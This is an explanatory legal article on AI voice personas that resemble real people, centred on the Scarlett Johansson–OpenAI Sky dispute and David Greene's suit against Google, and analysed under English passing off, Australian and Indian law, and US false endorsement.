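# When an AI product's persona makes users think a real person is involved

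## What a persona can lead users to believe about a real person

Users usually encounter an AI product through a persona, which includes its name, voice, face, manner and backstory, as well as the marketing that introduces it. Some personas resemble a real person closely enough that users believe that person was involved in the product. They may believe this even when the company copied nothing from the person. The legal rules that apply are older than the technology, and the leading US cases on imitated voices concern television and radio commercials from the 1980s.

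### OpenAI's Sky voice

The best-known dispute of this kind arose in May 2024 between OpenAI and the actress Scarlett Johansson over Sky, a voice in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT.

OpenAI had started casting a year earlier. According to its own timeline, *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024), its casting directors put out a call on May 10, 2023, received over 400 submissions in under a week and narrowed them to 14 actors, from whom OpenAI picked five. The flier asked for nonunion actors who sounded between 25 and 45 and had "warm, engaging [and] charismatic" voices, according to The Washington Post's *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show* (2024). OpenAI hired the actress who voiced Sky in June, and the five actors recorded in San Francisco in June and July.

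On September 11, 2023, when Sky had been recorded but not yet released, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke to Johansson about voicing ChatGPT. She had already played Samantha, a talking computer system that a lonely man falls in love with, in the 2013 film *Her*. Johansson declined through her agent a week later. On September 25, OpenAI launched the five voices, including Sky.

On May 10, 2024, Altman asked Johansson's team whether she might reconsider. On May 13, OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o, a new model built for more natural spoken conversation, with the Sky voice. Altman posted the single word "her" on X the same day, according to Marie Claire's *Scarlett Johansson Is "Shocked, Angered" Over ChatGPT Voice*. Johansson's lawyers wrote two letters asking exactly how OpenAI had made the voice. OpenAI paused Sky on May 19, and Johansson published a statement the next day.

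Gerut (2024), in *Scarlett Johansson said she was forced to hire legal counsel*, reports both Johansson's account and OpenAI's. Johansson said she refused Altman's offer and then heard a voice so like her own that her "closest friends and news outlets could not tell the difference". She took Altman's post as a hint that the likeness was intentional, and said OpenAI "reluctantly" agreed to remove the voice. OpenAI said Sky was the natural speaking voice of a different professional actress, whom it would not name for privacy reasons. Altman said that OpenAI had cast this actress before approaching Johansson, had never intended a resemblance, and had paused the voice out of respect for her. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer and by OpenAI's account the person who decided on the voices, had told NPR that Sky was "not based on the movie or a sci-fi story", as Fortune (2024) reported.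 The two sides also disagree on smaller points. Johansson said Altman approached her again two days before the launch, while OpenAI's dates put it at three days. She understood the first offer as a request to voice the system, but OpenAI says it wanted her as a sixth voice alongside the other five.

OpenAI has the stronger case on the narrow question of copying. The Post's reporters saw documents, interviewed people involved in the casting, spoke to the actress's agent and heard brief recordings of her first voice test, in which her natural voice sounded identical to Sky. The agent said OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or *Her* to the actress. The theory then circulating on social media, that OpenAI had built Sky from the film's audio, therefore looks wrong. The theory that OpenAI looked for a substitute after Johansson refused also looks wrong, because OpenAI had already recorded the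 actress before Johansson refused.

Some of that evidence came from OpenAI itself, though, and none of it shows what Altman had in mind. Altman had called *Her* his favorite movie about AI. OpenAI says he did not follow the casting closely, but Connecticut Public's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT*, an NPR report, listed as still unknown whether he had privately told the casting team to use Johansson as inspiration. Mark Humphrey, an intellectual property lawyer whom the Post interviewed, thought OpenAI would have to explain why it contacted her in May, just before the launch, if nobody wanted Sky to sound like her. One possible innocent explanation is that the company wanted a film star in addition to the five voices it had, but a jury would have had to decide whether to believe that.

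No jury is reported to have decided the dispute. All-In Predictions (2025), a website that tracks whether forecasts came true, found no evidence of a lawsuit or settlement through late 2025. It is a weak source, but two other accounts are consistent with its finding. *Can celebrities lose the right to their voice?* (von Keitz, 2025) described the issues as still in dispute that November, and an August 2026 retelling, TechRadar's *When I heard the released demo, I was shocked, angered*, ends with the removal of the voice. The parties may have settled privately.

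### What a user might believe

Suppose Johansson is right that her friends could not tell the voices apart. That still leaves open what they thought had happened. Someone who hears a familiar-sounding voice in an AI product might believe any of these:

1. This is the person.
2. The person recorded the voice for the company, or licensed it.
3. The person endorses the product.
4. Some human being is there, nobody in particular.
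5. This reminds me of someone.

A user who thinks a real person is speaking attributes the words to that person as well as the voice. Few ChatGPT users are likely to have thought Johansson was personally answering their questions, but the mistake is easier to make with a finished recording. Google's NotebookLM turns a user's documents into a podcast-style conversation between two AI hosts. David Greene, a former host of NPR's *Morning Edition*, sued Google in January 2026, alleging that the male host has his voice. Someone who heard an unlabeled clip could mistake it for a show Greene presented. According to Newser's *Radio Host Alleges Google's AI Podcast Voice Mimics Him*, Greene objects that users can put words in his mouth, including views he would reject. This harm is greatest when listeners think he is really speaking.

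Users can know that a machine is talking and still believe that a real person recorded or licensed the voice. Greene says that friends, colleagues and listeners assumed he had licensed his voice to Google. Their guess was sensible, since such deals exist. According to his complaint, *Greene v. Google* (2026), Speechify, an app that reads text aloud, signed contracts with Gwyneth Paltrow and Snoop Dogg before making AI versions of their voices. People who follow the industry know about these deals, so they may well be more likely than others to make this mistake.

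Users may also believe that a real person endorses a product, which is different from believing that she supplied its voice. Sky's actress sold the use of her voice, but the public does not know who she is, so her participation does not serve as an endorsement of ChatGPT. A celebrity can endorse a product that sounds nothing like her. By Johansson's account, much of what Altman wanted from her was reassurance for consumers, as he told her that she could help them feel comfortable with AI. The "her" post matters most to the question of endorsement. Some users could have read it as news that Johansson had given her blessing, and others as a remark that the technology had caught up with the film. We cannot tell from the post alone how many users read it either way.

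Users can believe that some human is present without thinking that a celebrity is involved. A caller might think that the voice on a company's helpline belongs to an employee. A real woman did record the Sky voice, but a user would be wrong to think that she, or anyone else, was listening. Misleading users in this way wrongs them without misusing any particular person's identity, and the law deals with it mainly through duties to disclose that they are talking to an AI.

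A persona can also remind a user of a real person without making them believe that the person is involved. In November 2023, six months before the dispute, mreime (2023) replied to *What is your favorite chatGPT Voice?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, with "Scarlett Johansson! Eh, I mean, “Sky”!" The joke works only if writer and reader both know that the two are different. Sky did remind people of Johansson, but a user who notices this and infers nothing about her involvement has no false belief, and so has not been deceived.

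A fair amount of what people offer as evidence of confusion is good evidence of resemblance but poor evidence of deception. David Greene's complaint alleges that the NotebookLM voice deceives listeners, and quotes a review from the Poynter Institute, a journalism organization, which found that one host "sounded eerily like" him. But the reviewer also calls that host "the David Greene imposter", which suggests that the voice had not fooled the reviewer.

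After OpenAI withdrew Sky, a poster in another forum thread, *OpenAI reveals details about ChatGPT voices along with special reference to Sky*, could not remember anyone claiming to really believe that Sky was Johansson. But this is one person's memory of some online discussions, and it covers only the most obvious mistake. Many users could have known that Johansson was not speaking and still assumed that OpenAI had paid her. A voice that merely reminds users of a real person can also lead them to a false belief when something else suggests a connection, such as a suggestive name or a post from the chief executive.

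### Where the resemblance comes from

The debate over Sky was mostly about how OpenAI had made it. A persona can come to resemble a real person in four ways, and knowing which one occurred helps in judging the company's conduct.

Cloning a person's voice is the most direct way for a persona to suggest that the person is involved. Engineers feed recordings of the person into a neural network, which can then produce new speech in that voice. According to the ABA Journal, an audio sample is all they need. OpenAI says it sampled each of its voices from the actor it had hired. By that account, its Sky voice is a clone, made with consent, of a woman whom the public cannot identify. The complaint about Sky was that it sounded like a different actress.

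A speech model trained on a large body of audio from many speakers may end up sounding close to one of them, even if nobody chose that person. Greene alleges that Google trained its system on recordings of him and chose his voice as the default. Google denies this and says the voice comes from a paid actor, according to OECD's *NPR Host Sues Google Over Alleged AI Voice Likeness Theft* (2026). Book narrators and others have sued Google and Meta over the alleged use of their voices to develop AI, and both companies have asked federal judges to dismiss the suits, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026). People can object to the use of their recordings in training even if the finished product doesn't sound like anyone in particular.

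A company can also hire someone who sounds like a known person. After the singer Bette Midler turned down a Ford commercial in the 1980s, Ford hired one of her backup singers and coached her to sound as much as possible like Midler's record, as Understanding AI's *Johansson's beef with OpenAI points to unclear laws on voice cloning* recounts. The snack maker Frito-Lay used an impersonator of Tom Waits. Midler and Waits both sued and won. None of this requires AI, though a company could also clone the imitator's voice.

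The last possibility is that the likeness is a coincidence, which is OpenAI's explanation of Sky. There are many actresses, and a casting brief that asks for warmth and charisma narrows the range of voices, so the chosen voice could resemble a famous one by chance. The actress said through her agent that it was "just my natural voice" and that people who knew her closely had never compared her to Johansson. An acoustic analysis commissioned by NPR found the two voices similar but probably not identical, but it cannot show whether the likeness came from chance or from a casting director's private preference. Even if a likeness is accidental, a company that knows about it and builds a marketing campaign around it is using it deliberately.

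A false belief can follow from any of the four. Users hear the voice and see the marketing, but not the training data or the casting file. If two products sound the same and arrive with the same publicity, users have the same reasons to draw the wrong conclusion. The Post's headline finding that OpenAI didn't copy Johansson's voice therefore doesn't settle whose voice users thought they were hearing in Sky. Greene's lawyers account for this by alleging both that Google "took, copied, or otherwise imitated" his recordings and that listeners believed the voice was his "regardless of the precise technical means used".

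Even an exact clone of a celebrity doesn't mislead users about her involvement if she licensed it and they assume that she did. How a persona was made still matters in court, where it can show what the company intended or decide a copyright claim. OpenAI might have defeated such a claim by showing that it never used Johansson's recordings. But KTVZ's *Why OpenAI should fear a Scarlett Johansson lawsuit* reported that Tiffany Li, a law professor at the University of San Francisco, thought Johansson had a viable right of publicity case whether or not OpenAI had used samples of her voice.

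### The legal claims

Li's right of publicity is one of three claims that a person in Johansson's position might bring, depending on the country.

In England and a number of other countries, passing off is the common-law wrong of misrepresenting one's goods or services as connected with someone else. The claimant must prove goodwill (the business that a trader's or public figure's reputation attracts), a misrepresentation likely to make customers believe in the connection, and resulting damage.

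False endorsement is a claim under section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, the US federal trademark statute, that a product wrongly suggests a person sponsors, approves of or is affiliated with it. The plaintiff must prove that consumers are likely to believe the false suggestion.

The right of publicity, under US state law, lets people control the commercial use of their identity, whether or not the use confuses anyone. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant exploited her identity without consent. Midler had to prove that her voice was distinctive and widely known, and that Ford had deliberately imitated it to sell a product.

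Passing off and false endorsement both depend on users wrongly believing that the person took part or approves. Merely reminding users of someone is not enough for either claim, but it may be enough under the right of publicity, because a company can profit from a reminder that deceives nobody. It can be hard to tell whose identity the reminder invokes. Fordham IPLJ's *Scarlett Johansson’s Fight Against OpenAI* asks where an actor's role stops and the real person begins, because listeners who heard Samantha in Sky may have recognized a character whom the director Spike Jonze created.

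American commentators on Sky mostly focused on the right of publicity. In Georgetown University's *OpenAI v. Scarlett Johansson?*, Georgetown law professor Kristelia García called it the primary legal issue. Greene's suit against Google also relies on this right, under both California's statute and its common law, and adds claims for unfair competition and unjust enrichment. Coats (2026) reported in *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* that a California judge overruled Google's demurrer in October 2026. A demurrer is an objection that a complaint would fail in law even if every fact in it were true, so the ruling lets the case continue without deciding whose voice the AI host has.

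## How passing off judges a persona

English judges developed passing off for traders whose rivals imitated their packaging, and they still define it in those terms. The leading case is *Reckitt & Colman v Borden*. Reckitt & Colman sold its Jif lemon juice in a squeezable plastic lemon, and Borden wanted to sell juice in a plastic lemon of its own. In 1990 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, unanimously upheld an injunction against Borden.

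In that case, Lord Oliver set out the three elements of passing off: goodwill, misrepresentation and damage. A trader has goodwill when buyers recognize a name or a style of packaging as the sign of his goods. The misrepresentation is whatever leads them, or is likely to lead them, to think that the defendant's goods are his. The damage can be actual or likely. A film star has no packaging and probably doesn't compete with a software company, so these elements are harder to apply to her.

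### What a public figure has to prove

A public figure can prove goodwill most easily by showing that companies already pay to use their name. The singer Rihanna, who sued the fashion chain Topshop over a T-shirt, had endorsement agreements with Nike, Gillette, Clinique and LG Mobile, and had worked on clothing with H&M, Gucci and Armani. *Common law* (Fairhurst, 2025), a set of slides by a partner at the law firm Lewis Silkin, rates the protection as fairly strong for people known for commercial collaborations and low for lesser-known people. The goodwill must also exist among customers in the UK, which a Hollywood actress could easily show but an American radio host might not.

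A picture can be a misrepresentation, and presumably so can a voice. But in a 1996 case that the department store Harrods brought against a school, Lord Justice Millett said the public must take the misrepresentation to mean that the claimant has made himself responsible for the quality of the defendant's goods or services. He gave the example of a local sports team, whose supporters know that a firm sponsors it but don't hold the firm responsible for how the team plays.

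Users may think that a celebrity licensed her voice to an AI company. If they also think that she approves of the product, they have made the kind of mistake that passing off covers. If they think only that she was paid, the position is less clear. Her voice would be part of the product, so listeners might think she is partly responsible for how it sounds, though hardly for whether the chatbot's answers are correct.

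A claimant only has to show that a substantial number of people would make the mistake. According to a case note on the lemon juice dispute, *Reckitt and Coleman Properties Ltd v Borden Inc*, it is no defence that more careful or more literate people would not have been misled.

Damage is usually the easiest element for a celebrity to prove. She may have lost a fee, or lost control over which products the public connects with her.

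### Eddie Irvine and the doctored photograph

For decades it was doubtful whether a famous person could bring a passing off claim against a business unlike his own. In 1947 Derek McCulloch, whom children knew from BBC radio as Uncle Mac, sued a company selling Uncle Mac's Puffed Wheat. He lost because a broadcaster and a cereal company had no common field of activity. The racing driver Eddie Irvine won without a common field of activity in *Irvine & Ors v TalkSport Ltd*, which ended in the Court of Appeal in 2003.

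In 1999 Talk Radio, a British station that was becoming the sports station TalkSport, sent boxes to 981 people who might buy advertising or arrange it for clients. Each box held a pair of boxer shorts and a leaflet about the station's Formula One coverage. The front of the leaflet showed Irvine in his Ferrari racing gear, listening to a radio with the station's logo on it. The station had lawfully bought the photograph from an agency, then changed the mobile phone in his hand into a radio.

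Mr Justice Laddie, the trial judge, held that Irvine did not need to share a field of activity with the station. Irvine had to prove that he had a significant reputation or goodwill at the time. He also had to prove that the station had given out "a false message" which "a not insignificant section of his market" would take to mean that he had endorsed, recommended or approved of the station.

The evidence on the second point came largely from one recipient. Ian Phillips, the commercial manager of a rival racing team, had telephoned Irvine's manager to congratulate him on the deal, hoping to get a free radio. Tim Bleakley, the station's sales director, answered that the boxes went to hardened marketing people who would see that the picture was a joke, and that a real deal with Irvine would have been national news. An AI company could say much the same about its early users, but the argument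 didn't work for the station. Laddie thought that someone as close to the sport as Phillips was, if anything, less likely than other people to be fooled, and he had not noticed the doctoring himself.

Laddie accepted that Bleakley had not meant to mislead anyone, but this was no defence, because a claimant does not have to prove intent. Intent is still evidence of what people understood, because, Laddie reasoned, the experts who designed the promotion "probably had a good idea" of the effect it would have. He concluded that they were at least partly trying to convey that Irvine listened to the station and endorsed it.

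The trial judge awarded Irvine only £2,000, or about £2 a leaflet. The Court of Appeal raised this to £25,000, more than double the roughly £11,400 the station had spent on the mailing. The judges asked what the station would have had to pay to use Irvine's endorsement lawfully. Irvine gave unchallenged evidence that he would not have endorsed the station for less than about £25,000, and all four of his endorsement deals that year were worth more. What the station could afford was irrelevant. A company that tries out a persona on a thousand people therefore can't count on low damages if the person it resembles charges high endorsement fees.

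### Rihanna's T-shirt

Irvine's victory did not give celebrities control over their images. In *Fenty & Ors v Arcadia & Anr* (2015), the Rihanna T-shirt case, Lord Justice Kitchin repeated in the Court of Appeal that English law has no "image right". A celebrity has to rely on another claim, such as breach of contract, breach of confidence, copyright or passing off.

Judges worry mainly that protecting a persona would create a monopoly. In a 1999 dispute over registering Elvis Presley's name as a trademark for toiletries, the Court of Appeal observed that people bought Elvis merchandise because it had Elvis on it, not because it came from a particular company. If courts assumed that only Presley's successors could sell such things, other traders would be shut out of a market they were entitled to enter.

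Topshop's T-shirt carried a large photograph of Rihanna, which an independent photographer had taken during a video shoot. He owned the copyright and had licensed the picture to Topshop. The chain sold about 12,000 of the shirts between March and August 2012, at £22 each for most of that time. Rihanna accepted that selling a garment with her picture on it is not passing off in itself, but she argued that buyers would think she had approved this one.

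The trial judge, Mr Justice Birss, had no evidence that anyone had actually been confused, but he found for Rihanna because of the picture on the shirt and Topshop's own publicity. The picture showed her with the hairstyle and headscarf from her latest album, so fans might well take it for official publicity. Topshop had also advertised its links with her for years. In 2010 it ran a competition to win a shopping appointment with her, which drew over 1,300 entries in four days. A week or two before the shirt went on sale, it tweeted that it was "Ridiculously excited!" to have her in its Oxford Circus store. The tweet was true and unobjectionable in itself, but Birss counted it against Topshop as part of the background against which customers saw the shirt.

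Topshop argued on appeal that fans wanted a picture of their idol and didn't care who had licensed it. Kitchin agreed that this is a real difficulty in merchandising cases. The claimant has to show that the image makes the goods "tell a lie", and that the lie affects whether people buy them. Often the only lie is that somebody licensed the goods, and buyers may not care about that. But Birss had found that many of Rihanna's fans treated her as a style icon and would buy the shirt because they thought she had approved it.

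Topshop also wanted the court to consider only shoppers who saw nothing in the picture about who had approved the shirt. Kitchin replied that this would require the judges to ignore reality, since the relevant customers included Rihanna fans who shopped at Topshop. He also upheld the injunction, which let Topshop keep selling the shirt only if it clearly told buyers that Rihanna had not approved it.

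Lord Justice Underhill agreed with the result but called the case "close to the borderline". He thought neither the picture nor Topshop's past association with Rihanna would have been enough alone. This is useful for assessing a persona because it means a court will look at what the company has said and done in public as well as at the likeness.

A passing-off claim based on likeness alone often fails. The supermarket Aldi sold a cloudy lemon cider in packaging that resembled that of the cider maker Thatchers. Thatchers sued for trademark infringement and passing off, and the passing-off claim failed. The law firm Mills & Reeve explains that Thatchers could not show that the packaging misled people about who had made, licensed or approved the cider, because shoppers know that imitation happens.

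### An actor's imitated voice

Irvine and Rihanna both sued over photographs that were unmistakably of them. The English case closest to a sound-alike is much older and concerns television commercials that Heinz ran in the 1950s, in which the actor Ron Moody imitated the distinctive voice of the film actor Alastair Sim. Sim asked for an injunction and didn't get one, but according to the law firm Reed Smith, the judge thought it would be a significant flaw in the law if a company could use someone's voice without consent purely for commercial gain.

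In *Sim v Heinz* (1959), the Court of Appeal refused to stop the commercials before trial, but it did not decide whether an actor can have goodwill in his voice, or whether an advertiser who imitates the voice is telling the audience that the actor took part. Sim had sued for libel as well as passing off. Judges very rarely grant early injunctions in libel cases, and the court was unwilling to give him the same order on the same facts for passing off. The decision is also limited by its date, because McCulloch's defeat over the puffed wheat was still good authority when Sim sued.

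An actor in Sim's position would have a better chance after *Irvine*. If a doctored photograph can make people think a driver endorses a radio station, an imitated voice can presumably make them think an actor endorses canned food. But no English court has yet had to decide whether a synthetic voice can create the same impression.

### Australia and India

Australian judges reached this point four decades earlier. In *Henderson v Radio Corporation* (1960), a company put a photograph of the Hendersons, two ballroom dancers, on the cover of a record called *Strictly for Dancing*. The couple were world-famous and had not authorized the picture, according to Quimbee's *Henderson v. Radio Corporation Pty. Ltd*. The Full Court of New South Wales upheld an injunction because buyers would think the couple recommended the record. It held that taking a professional recommendation without paying for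 it is an injury in itself, even if the parties don't compete.

Two cases over the 1986 film *Crocodile Dundee* went further. Paul Hogan, its star, sued two souvenir shops whose sign showed a koala in Dundee's hat and vest, carrying a knife. He won in 1988. Mr Justice Pincus thought it artificial to ask whether tourists had any view about licensing. He thought the real wrong was that the shops had appropriated the character's image to sell their goods. Taken at face value, his reasoning comes close to the image right that English judges refuse to recognize.

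Hogan's other claim was against Pacific Dunlop, whose television commercial for shoes parodied the film's best-known scene, in which a mugger pulls a knife on Dundee and Dundee pulls out a bigger one. Viewers could tell that the actor was not Hogan. Hogan won again, and the Full Federal Court upheld the result in 1989, with Mr Justice Sheppard dissenting. The trial judge, Mr Justice Gummow, had still required a misrepresentation, but the majority on appeal were willing to find one in a fairly vague association between the shoes and the character. Mr Justice Burchett pointed out that advertisers want that association and don't need to make precise claims.

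Hogan also relied on a statutory ban on misleading or deceptive conduct by businesses, now part of the Australian Consumer Law. Claimants don't have to prove goodwill under this law, so it can help people who aren't famous enough for passing off. Copyright doesn't protect against sound-alikes in Australia, according to Mondaq. A person whose voice an AI product imitates therefore has to use passing off or the statute, and both have difficulties.

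Indian courts have gone further, in cases about AI. In 2025 the film singer Asha Bhosle sued Mayk, a US company that offered an AI version of her voice, and the Bombay High Court granted her an interim injunction. It held that supplying a tool that turns any voice into a celebrity's without the celebrity's permission violates their personality rights. The same court had reached a similar result for the singer Arijit Singh in 2024. Neither order depended on listeners believing that the singer had taken part. But Indian judges often make interim orders before the defendants have argued their side in full, so these are weaker authority than *Irvine* or *Fenty*. They also concerned tools that offered a named singer's voice, whereas Sky did not use Johansson's name or, by OpenAI's account, her recordings.

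### Applying the test to Sky

If Johansson had sued OpenAI in London, she would have had little trouble proving goodwill. British audiences know her, and she has advertised products from perfume to soda machines. OpenAI's attempts to hire her also suggest that her name was worth money to an AI company.

Johansson played Samantha in *Her* entirely by voice, so many people know what she sounds like without seeing her. OpenAI might argue that her goodwill is in her name and face rather than her voice, but that argument would be weaker against her than against most actresses. If people recognize the voice as Samantha's, however, some of the goodwill may belong to the film's makers.

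Misrepresentation is the hardest element for Johansson to prove. The voice had been available in ChatGPT since September 2023 as Sky, one of five voices, and OpenAI did not mention her. For those eight months she would have had little more than a resemblance to rely on. Her case becomes much stronger from May 13, 2024, when OpenAI demonstrated the voice in a conversational assistant much like Samantha and Altman posted "her". She then has both a specific likeness and public conduct by the company that points to her, the combination that Underhill found just sufficient in *Fenty*.

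This is weaker evidence than Rihanna had, though. Topshop had offered the public a shopping appointment with Rihanna and had publicized her visit to its store. Johansson had no public connection with OpenAI, since both the offer and her refusal were private. A one-word post could refer to the film without implying that its star had agreed to anything. Murati's statement that Sky had nothing to do with the movie also helps OpenAI, although users who never saw it could still have been misled.

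Johansson would not have to prove that the average ChatGPT user was fooled. The trial judge in *Fenty* concentrated on fans, and Johansson could concentrate on users who knew the film and saw the post. But these users may also be the most likely to take the post as a joke about the technology. They might resemble Aldi's shoppers, who recognize an imitation and draw no conclusion about who approved it. However, most shoppers have seen plenty of supermarket imitations, while few people in 2024 had much experience of AI voices that sounded like film stars. Some users knew that celebrities license their voices, and could reasonably have thought that Johansson had done so.

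The belief would also have to matter to users. Johansson says Altman told her that her voice would make people more comfortable with AI. If he did, it would be awkward for OpenAI to argue that people used ChatGPT because it was useful and would have done so whoever supplied the voice.

If she got that far, damage would be easy to prove. She could claim the fee that OpenAI would have had to pay her. Her refusal of the job would not reduce that fee to nothing, because Laddie assessed Irvine's damages by imagining a willing buyer and a willing seller, neither of whom could veto the deal. The voice was withdrawn only six days after the post, but that might not help OpenAI, since the small size of the Talk Radio mailing did little to help the station. She could also say that she had lost control over whether the public connected her with AI, a connection she had evidently decided against.

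OpenAI's casting records would help its case on intent, because they suggest that it chose the voice actress for her own voice before Johansson refused. They are weaker evidence of what OpenAI meant to convey the following May, when Altman approached Johansson again just before the launch and then posted the film's title. A judge could infer that he wanted users to think of Johansson, and could treat that intention as some evidence that they did. But it would not by itself show that he wanted them to believe she had agreed to take part.

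On the published facts, Johansson would probably have lost in England, though not by much. She would have had a better chance in Australia, where Hogan stopped a shoe commercial that also alluded to a film. In England, she mainly lacked evidence that a substantial number of British users thought she had agreed. A survey might have supplied it, if she could have persuaded the judge to admit one.

### Proposals for a new right in the UK

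The British government is considering whether to give people something closer to an image right. It published its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* on March 18, 2026, and ministers promised to consult on digital replicas, which are realistic computer-generated versions of an identifiable person's voice or likeness. According to the law firm Wiggin, one option is a new "digital replica or personality right", though the government also wants to protect legitimate uses of the technology. SCL's *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report* records that a House of Lords committee had asked the government to close gaps in the protection of identity, style and digital replicas.

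The government planned to open the consultation in the summer, according to SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026). It missed that date. On October 13 Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the House of Commons committee on culture and media, wrote to the responsible minister to ask when the consultation would begin. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she also asked which department was now in charge of AI and copyright, because a government reorganization had left this unclear. She asked for an answer by October 30.

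Performers were still campaigning for the right a month later, when the actors' union Equity published an open letter on November 30 urging the government to introduce "personality rights" against unauthorized deepfakes. The signatories included Judi Dench, Cate Blanchett, Kate Winslet and Ian McKellen, according to Euronews' *Judi Dench and Cate Blanchett among actors urging UK government* (2026). *Cate Blanchett, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and More Urge UK Government* (Bryant, 2026) reports more than 6,000 signatures.

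Whether a new right would help someone in Johansson's position depends on how Parliament defines a replica. In *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*, the Labour MP Chi Onwurah described a bill to ban digital twins of people who have not explicitly consented. She planned to introduce it under a procedure that gives a backbencher ten minutes to propose a law and seldom produces one. Her provisional definition covers a digital replica or electronic representation "of an individual", with characteristics such as speech and personality. OpenAI says the individual in Sky's case was the actress it hired, who had consented. Johansson would have to argue that the voice also represented her because listeners recognized her in it. A law that defined a replica by whose recordings went into it would cover voice clones but not sound-alikes. Defining it by whom listeners recognize would cover both, but an actress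 who happens to sound like a star might then find it harder to sell her own voice.

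## How US law judges a false endorsement

Unlike passing off, which judges created, the American claim for false endorsement rests on a statute, section 43(a)(1)(A) of the Lanham Act. The section applies to anyone who uses a "word, term, name, symbol, or device" in commerce in a way "likely to cause confusion, or to cause mistake, or to deceive". The confusion can be about whether two people or businesses are connected, or whether one sponsored or approved the other's goods. The list doesn't mention voices or faces, but courts read "symbol, or device" broadly enough to include them.

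A celebrity who sues must show two things. Her identity must work like a trademark, meaning that people take it as a sign of who stands behind a product, and consumers must be likely to believe, wrongly, that she sponsors or approves of this one. She doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.* (2025), a case about cloned voices, Judge J. Paul Oetken noted that the Lanham Act doesn't require knowledge or intent. But showing that a company used her identity isn't enough. In *Cairns v. Franklin Mint Co.*, a dispute over Princess Diana dolls and plates, the US District Court for the Central District of California held that the statute bars only uses that suggest sponsorship or approval.

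### Tom Waits and the Doritos commercial

The leading case on an imitated voice is *Waits v. Frito-Lay, Inc.* (1992), which the singer Tom Waits won against Frito-Lay and its advertising agency, Tracy-Locke. Judge Boochever wrote the opinion for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Waits has a gravelly voice, and he had explained in interviews for years why he refused to do commercials.

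Tracy-Locke wanted a radio commercial for a new kind of Doritos and modeled it on "Step Right Up", a 1976 Waits song that makes fun of advertising. After executives disliked the first singer, the agency auditioned Stephen Carter, a Dallas musician who had spent over ten years perfecting a Waits imitation. The musical director told Carter not to expect the job because such a close likeness could cause legal trouble, but he got it. At the recording session, the producer, whom Waits had once quickly turned down for a Diet Coke commercial, asked Carter to tone the imitation down. Nobody liked the toned-down version, so the producer recorded another with a different singer as a precaution. On the day of release, an agency executive spoke to a lawyer by phone for ten minutes but didn't mention that the singer sounded like Waits. Frito-Lay chose Carter's version after the agency promised to cover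 it against a lawsuit.

More than 250 stations ran the commercial in September and October 1988. Waits heard it while appearing on a Los Angeles radio program. He sued for false endorsement and, under California law, for misappropriation of his voice. Three months before the commercial aired, the Ninth Circuit had recognized this second claim, a form of the right of publicity, for Bette Midler.

At the 1990 trial, jurors listened to Waits's records and to the commercial. Many witnesses testified that they had believed Waits was singing. The jury found that his voice was distinctive and widely known, that the defendants had deliberately imitated it, and that consumers were likely to think he endorsed the chips. It also found that the defendants had acted with oppression, fraud or malice, which allowed it to add punitive damages.

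| Award | Amount | Result on appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Misappropriation: market value of his services | $100,000 | Upheld |
| Misappropriation: injury to his peace, happiness and feelings | $200,000 | Upheld |
| Misappropriation: injury to his goodwill, standing and future publicity value | $75,000 | Upheld |
| Punitive damages against Tracy-Locke | $1.5 million | Upheld |
| Punitive damages against Frito-Lay | $500,000 | Upheld |
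| False endorsement | $100,000 | Vacated |
| Attorney's fees | Set by the trial court | Upheld |

The appeals court vacated the false endorsement award, without objection from Waits, because it paid him a second time for the market value of his singing. He kept $2.375 million in damages, all under state law. The federal claim was still worth bringing because it let him keep his attorney's fees. The Lanham Act lets a court award fees in exceptional cases, and the finding of oppression, fraud or malice made this one exceptional.

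Frito-Lay argued that Waits couldn't sue because he didn't compete with a snack company, much the same objection that defeated Uncle Mac in England. Boochever replied that someone in Waits's position will rarely if ever be a competitor, yet is the best person to enforce the law. Later opinions cite the Ninth Circuit's *Waits v. Frito-Lay, Inc.* as abrogated "on other grounds" by *Lexmark*, a 2014 Supreme Court decision. *Lexmark* concerned who can sue for false advertising, which is a separate issue from the holding in *Waits* that an imitated voice can be a false endorsement.

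For the misappropriation claim, the trial judge told jurors that people who knew Waits's voice had to have believed he was singing, not just been reminded of him. The appeals court declined to say whether California law requires this. For the false endorsement claim, jurors had to consider whether ordinary consumers would be confused about whether Waits sang on the commercial and whether he endorsed the product.

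In a commercial, those two beliefs are almost the same, because anyone who praises a corn chip is endorsing it. But a chatbot that explains a tax form in a familiar voice isn't promoting the product, so a user can hold one belief without the other.

### The celebrity confusion factors

Judges in the Ninth Circuit assess confusion with a checklist that they borrowed from ordinary trademark disputes. They adapted it to celebrities in *Downing v. Abercrombie & Fitch*, decided in 2001 with an opinion by Judge Hug. The clothing chain had paid a photographer $100 for a picture of surfers at a 1965 championship. It printed the picture in its catalog with their names, without asking them, and sold copies of the shirts they were wearing. The appeals court sent the surfers' claims to trial. The law firm Fross Zelnick's *Use of Deceased Celebrity's Image On T-Shirts Constitutes False Endorsement* (2019)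 gives the eight factors, which are, in plainer words:

1. how well the product's intended audience recognizes the celebrity
2. how closely the celebrity's fame relates to the product
3. how similar the likeness is to the real person
4. evidence of actual confusion
5. the marketing channels
6. how much care buyers are likely to take
7. the defendant's intent in choosing the likeness
8. the likelihood that the product lines will expand

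Most ChatGPT users have heard of Scarlett Johansson, but to claim false endorsement over Sky, she would have to show that they also know her voice. The public doesn't know the actress who recorded Sky. Oetken, quoting an earlier decision, accepted that consumers would not infer an endorsement from a completely anonymous face. If OpenAI had cloned the actress's voice without her consent, she would have had to bring claims other than false endorsement.

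The products in these disputes are unusually close to the work the person is known for. Waits's career had nothing to do with corn chips, whereas Johansson had played a talking computer system, and David Greene presented the kind of audio program that NotebookLM generates. The jurors in *Waits* judged the similarity by ear, but a jury today would probably hear from acoustic experts as well.

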